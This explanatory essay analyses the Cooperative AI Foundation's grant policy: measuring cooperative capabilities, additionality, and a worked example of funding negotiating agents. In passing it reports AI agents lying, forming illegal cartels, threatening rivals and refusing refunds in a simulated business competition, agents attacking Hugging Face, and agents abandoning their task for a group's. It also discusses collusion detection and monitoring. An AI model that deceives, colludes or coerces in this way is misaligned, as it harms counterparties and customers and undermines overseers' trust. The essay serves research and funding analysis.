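The Cooperative AI Foundation started with a $15 million philanthropic commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. Its mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, for the benefit of all. The foundation acknowledges that such research can also make AI better at deception and threats, and it has a policy intended to address this risk.

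### Skills that help in many settings

The foundation's policy, which it calls differential progress on cooperative intelligence, applies differential technology development to agents' skills. The foundation wants to advance capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to capabilities that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. Because this aim is relative, a project may improve a skill with harmful uses and still fit the policy, as long as it improves beneficial skills considerably more.

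The policy goes back to a March 2022 online seminar by Jesse Clifton, then a research analyst at the foundation, and Sammy Martin, then a doctoral student in London. They argued that the foundation could not know whether it was making differential progress without a rigorous way to define and measure it, and they presented early work on doing so. Clifton has since become a trustee of the foundation and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures.

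An invented example shows why the definition is difficult. Suppose a skill raises joint welfare by 3 in nine kinds of negotiation but lowers it by 20 in a tenth, where both sides use the skill to make threats. If all ten kinds are equally common, the skill raises joint welfare by 0.7 on average. If the tenth is twice as common as each of the others, the skill lowers joint welfare by about 1.2 on average. The skill helps in a wide range of environments in both cases, so a funder also needs to know how often each situation occurs and how bad the worst one is.

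### What the calls ask for

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation was open to proposals on almost any topic in the field, but a large majority of those it received were out of scope. It funded three proposals for about £660,000 in total, less than half of what it had budgeted, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024). The foundation had money but too few suitable projects, so it rewrote the programme around specific research areas. It gave the highest priority to evaluating the capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation.

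In its call on capabilities, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to define and measure them, argue whether they are desirable, find out how training produces them, and study what happens when some agents are more capable than others. The Foundation particularly wants measures that distinguish good uses of a skill from bad ones, which quizzes on false beliefs do not do.

In the same call, the foundation invites research on whether, and how far, beneficial cooperative capabilities can be developed separately. Three years after the seminar, it was still looking for evidence that its policy could work. This research is reasonable to fund, but the need for it means that the policy is not yet a tested method.

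In the companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to study traits such as spite or a preference for a particular idea of fairness. The foundation does not want agents that cooperate with everyone, since companies are unlikely to deploy an agent that others can easily exploit. It also asks whether good propensities survive further training, which matters if a developer releases an agent that others can modify.

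One grant deals directly with harmful skills. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for work in 2025 and 2026 on measuring the capabilities behind coercion and modelling the risks at different capability levels. With such a measure, researchers could discover that a training method meant to make agents better at promises had improved their threats even more. Someone who wants a coercive agent could also use the measure as a training target. That risk seems smaller than the risk of publishing a trained agent, because that person would still have to do the training.

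### The 2026 fund

On 11 June 2026 the foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. The partners planned to choose the projects in autumn 2026, and the foundation's blog does not list any awards yet, so the call is the only evidence of their priorities.

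The research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* has four parts. Researchers can build realistic test environments, study how groups of agents behave, strengthen the systems agents use for identity, reputation and commitment, or develop ways to oversee agents and intervene. The last part includes detecting collusion and tracing a failure back to the agents that caused it.

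The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists what the partners will not fund. They exclude work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, including at cooperation in general, unless it has a clear safety motivation. They also exclude training that makes single agents more cooperative if researchers then test the agents only alone or in pairs. AI that helps people negotiate with each other is out of scope too, although the foundation had earlier given $213,707 to a Harvard project on using AI to help humanitarian negotiators. The partners exclude some topics because they have other sources of support or don't fit the call's technical focus, so an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean they consider the work harmful.

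| Programme | Building skills | Measuring and understanding | Monitoring and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants listed in December 2024 | About four of twelve mainly develop ways for agents to learn or decide | About eight develop tests, concepts or theory | None as its main aim |
| Two priority calls of 2025 | Limited to studying how training produces skills and traits | Main purpose | Not a main aim |
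| 2026 fund | Excluded without a clear safety motivation | Two of four areas | One area, supported by work on identity and reputation |

(The split of the twelve grants is a rough sorting of the summaries published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, and several projects do more than one thing.)

The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore emphasizes measurement, and monitoring has become more important since 2025. The foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes a talk in which Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, named multi-agent evaluations and collusion detection among the promising areas. The foundation's policy memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends standard agent identities, continuous monitoring and incident reports.

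Schmidt Sciences still invites researchers to build new methods by which agents can make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. It is especially interested in commitments that are conditional on each other and that users can verifiably revoke. To keep such commitments credible, researchers would have to specify when and how a party may withdraw.

### What test-ban seismology cost

The policy also depends on additionality, because a grant for something that would happen anyway achieves very little. Seismic monitoring sets a high standard for additionality. In September 1959 the US Department of Defense started a research programme on detecting and identifying foreign nuclear explosions. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, not adjusted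 for inflation, including the cost of setting up and running large seismic arrays.

The Defense Department's research agency then budgeted another $262 million from 1970 to 1987, again not adjusted for inflation. The yearly amount fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $16 million by 1987.

A large budget does not prove additionality, since governments sometimes pay for things that others would have built. The National Research Council offers somewhat better evidence from the 1990s, when a university research programme had budget trouble every year and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. Their work on test monitoring seems to have depended on reliable public money. But the United States also wanted to know about Soviet tests for military reasons, so it might have paid for much of the early work without any hope of a treaty. The spending shows that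 a government can sustain a technology with no commercial market, but not how much of that spending arms control made possible.

### Skills that companies already want

Agents that negotiate do have a market. Google DeepMind expects that millions of agents from different organisations will soon be negotiating and transacting with one another (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Anderson expects developers to train agents together on a larger scale as they prepare them for bigger tasks (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, 2026). A grant to train agents together may therefore change little, or only help companies reach their goal sooner.

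Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is a 90 percent chance some company will build a negotiating skill within a year, and a grant would make it certain, adding 10 percentage points. Suppose also that there is only a 20 percent chance anyone will build a good test of whether the skill exploits weaker parties, and a grant would raise that to 80 percent. The second grant adds 60 points, so it does six times as much good if the test and the skill are equally valuable. If the first grant brings the skill forward by three months, society also has three months less to prepare for its misuse.

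The Cooperative AI Foundation applies this reasoning in *Research Grants 2025*, which says the foundation is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results because such work can usually attract other money. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists selection criteria for the 2026 fund, including whether a market or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* explains more generally that companies often have weaker incentives to do basic safety research than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are widely shared or far off.

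Outside money can make a difference even to a skill that companies want. A company has reason to build an agent that does well for its customer, and much less reason to care how the agent treats everyone else. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained its model Claude on business tasks and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. So two methods can both produce commercially competent agents that behave very differently, and a funder may influence which method developers choose.

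That influence depends on developers using the results. They might adopt a test because they want a good score, or a safeguard because it is free and easy to add. Google DeepMind's part in the 2026 fund makes this more likely, but it also gives a company that builds agents a say in which research on the risks of agents gets funded. The best evidence for this argument would be a case of a developer changing its training because of a funded project, but the foundation's grant summaries do not describe one.

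The argument that support changes little therefore applies more strongly to a general ability to negotiate, while the argument about variants is stronger for tests and safeguards. The July 2026 incident fits this division. OpenAI needed no grant to train agents to work together, but an outside test of how readily agents abandon their own task for a group's task might have been useful.

### A limit on general capability

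*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes an additional limit. It recommends that safety researchers avoid capabilities externalities, which are gains in general ability that arise as a side effect of research on a safety goal. More general ability can make an AI system safer or more dangerous, and plenty of other researchers are working on it. The paper applies this limit to cooperative AI, recommending that researchers make agents better at situations where everyone can gain without adding to general ability.

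They suggest measuring the safety goal and general capability together. Suppose that across existing models, each extra point on a reasoning test goes with 2 extra points on a test of fair negotiation. One training method adds 10 points on negotiation and 1 on reasoning. That reasoning gain would normally go with only 2 points on negotiation, so the method improved negotiation by 8 points more than expected. Another method adds 10 points on negotiation and 5 on reasoning. A generally better model would be expected to gain all 10 negotiation points, so the funder has in effect paid for capability research.

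In at least one field, image classification, a specific ability can improve without much gain in general ability. More accurate classifiers are usually better at noticing unusual images, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve this ability without much change in accuracy. It is less clear whether negotiation can be improved separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* found that larger models do not reliably coordinate better, which suggests that there is something to improve besides general ability. But negotiating also requires planning and reasoning, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list among the general goals that should make a safety researcher cautious.

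The limit catches different problems from the foundation's policy, so a funder needs both checks. Training an agent to guess the highest price a customer will pay might make it better at taking advantage of people without changing its reasoning score, in which case it would pass the limit. Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples of good research also need more than a check on general capability, because they include agents that help strangers and return favours, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped their peers in much the same way.

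Their rough ratings from 2022 gave cooperative AI the highest possible score for neglectedness. That score looks out of date for training agents to work together, but may still hold for studying how agents with different owners treat each other.

### A proposal to train negotiating agents

Suppose a university team asks for $300,000 to train agents to negotiate deliveries between suppliers and shops. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a similar project, giving $450,000 to researchers at the University of Washington and Berkeley for work on cooperation and negotiation in language models from 2023 to 2025. Those researchers planned to test models' skill at negotiating, deceiving, modelling others and moral reasoning, and to develop better methods for cooperation, whereas the hypothetical team would do only the training.

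The team's agent makes offers and can accept them without asking anyone. The funder could ask for a comparison with a version that needs a manager's approval before a deal is binding. If the version with approval keeps most of the gain, there is little reason to fund the one without it.

The second and third questions, about other uses and about access, need a test in which some agents have the training and others don't. Each negotiation in this example can create £100. Two untrained agents reach a deal 60 percent of the time and share the gain equally, so each gets £30 on average. Here are three results that training might have:

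| What training does | Trained agent against untrained agent | Two trained agents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds more deals and shares the gain | £45 and £35 | £40 each | Support |
| Finds more deals but takes most of the gain | £60 and £20 | £40 each | Redirect |
| Teaches threats that often end in no deal | £60 and £10 | £20 each | Refuse |

If training has the first result, even an untrained counterpart gains £5, so the skill does little harm if it spreads unevenly. If the trained agent instead leaves each untrained shop £10 worse off per negotiation, the joint total still rises from £60 to £80, so a funder that looks only at the total would support the project. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it must consider different perspectives because advances in its field may not benefit everyone, so it has a reason to look at the shares too. It could instead fund an agent that advises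 small shops, or a safeguard against the tactics the trained agent uses to take a larger share. Threats are worse, because wider access to them would reduce the joint total to £40.

The table leaves out the shops' customers. If two suppliers' agents also learned not to undercut each other, even the result in the first row could be harmful overall. The team should therefore test the agents in a market with several suppliers and record what customers pay.

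If the team publishes the trained model, every shop can use the skill, but nobody can withdraw it. Before that, another group should try to retrain the agent to maximise its own side's profit. If a few hundred pounds' worth of computing removes the agent's honesty, the team could publish the test and keep the model on a server that it can switch off. Small shops would then depend on the team for access, so keeping the ability to withdraw the skill can make it harder to share.

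Funding the training adds little if a company is about to release an equally good negotiator. The funder could still pay for the tests, which would apply to the company's product as well as the team's. If the company's agent also exploits untrained counterparts and the team has a method that prevents this, the release strengthens the case for funding that method.

The funder should also refuse to pay for the training if the general capability check shows that the trained agent negotiates better only because it reasons better at everything, even if the results match the first row. It might still fund the market test.

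As written, the proposal would probably fail under the Cooperative AI Foundation's exclusions for 2026, because its main product is a more capable agent. A test market with agents from several owners, some of them hostile, would fit the call much better. The exclusions are a sensible default, but read strictly, they could also rule out a training method that protects counterparts if researchers had tested it only on pairs of agents. Asking for a larger test would solve this, since how an agent treats one partner may not predict what it does in a market.

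The funder can decide in stages. Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects through one-year gifts, and later payments depend on progress. The first year's money could pay for the test market and a small training run, and the second year's could depend on which row of the table the results resemble.
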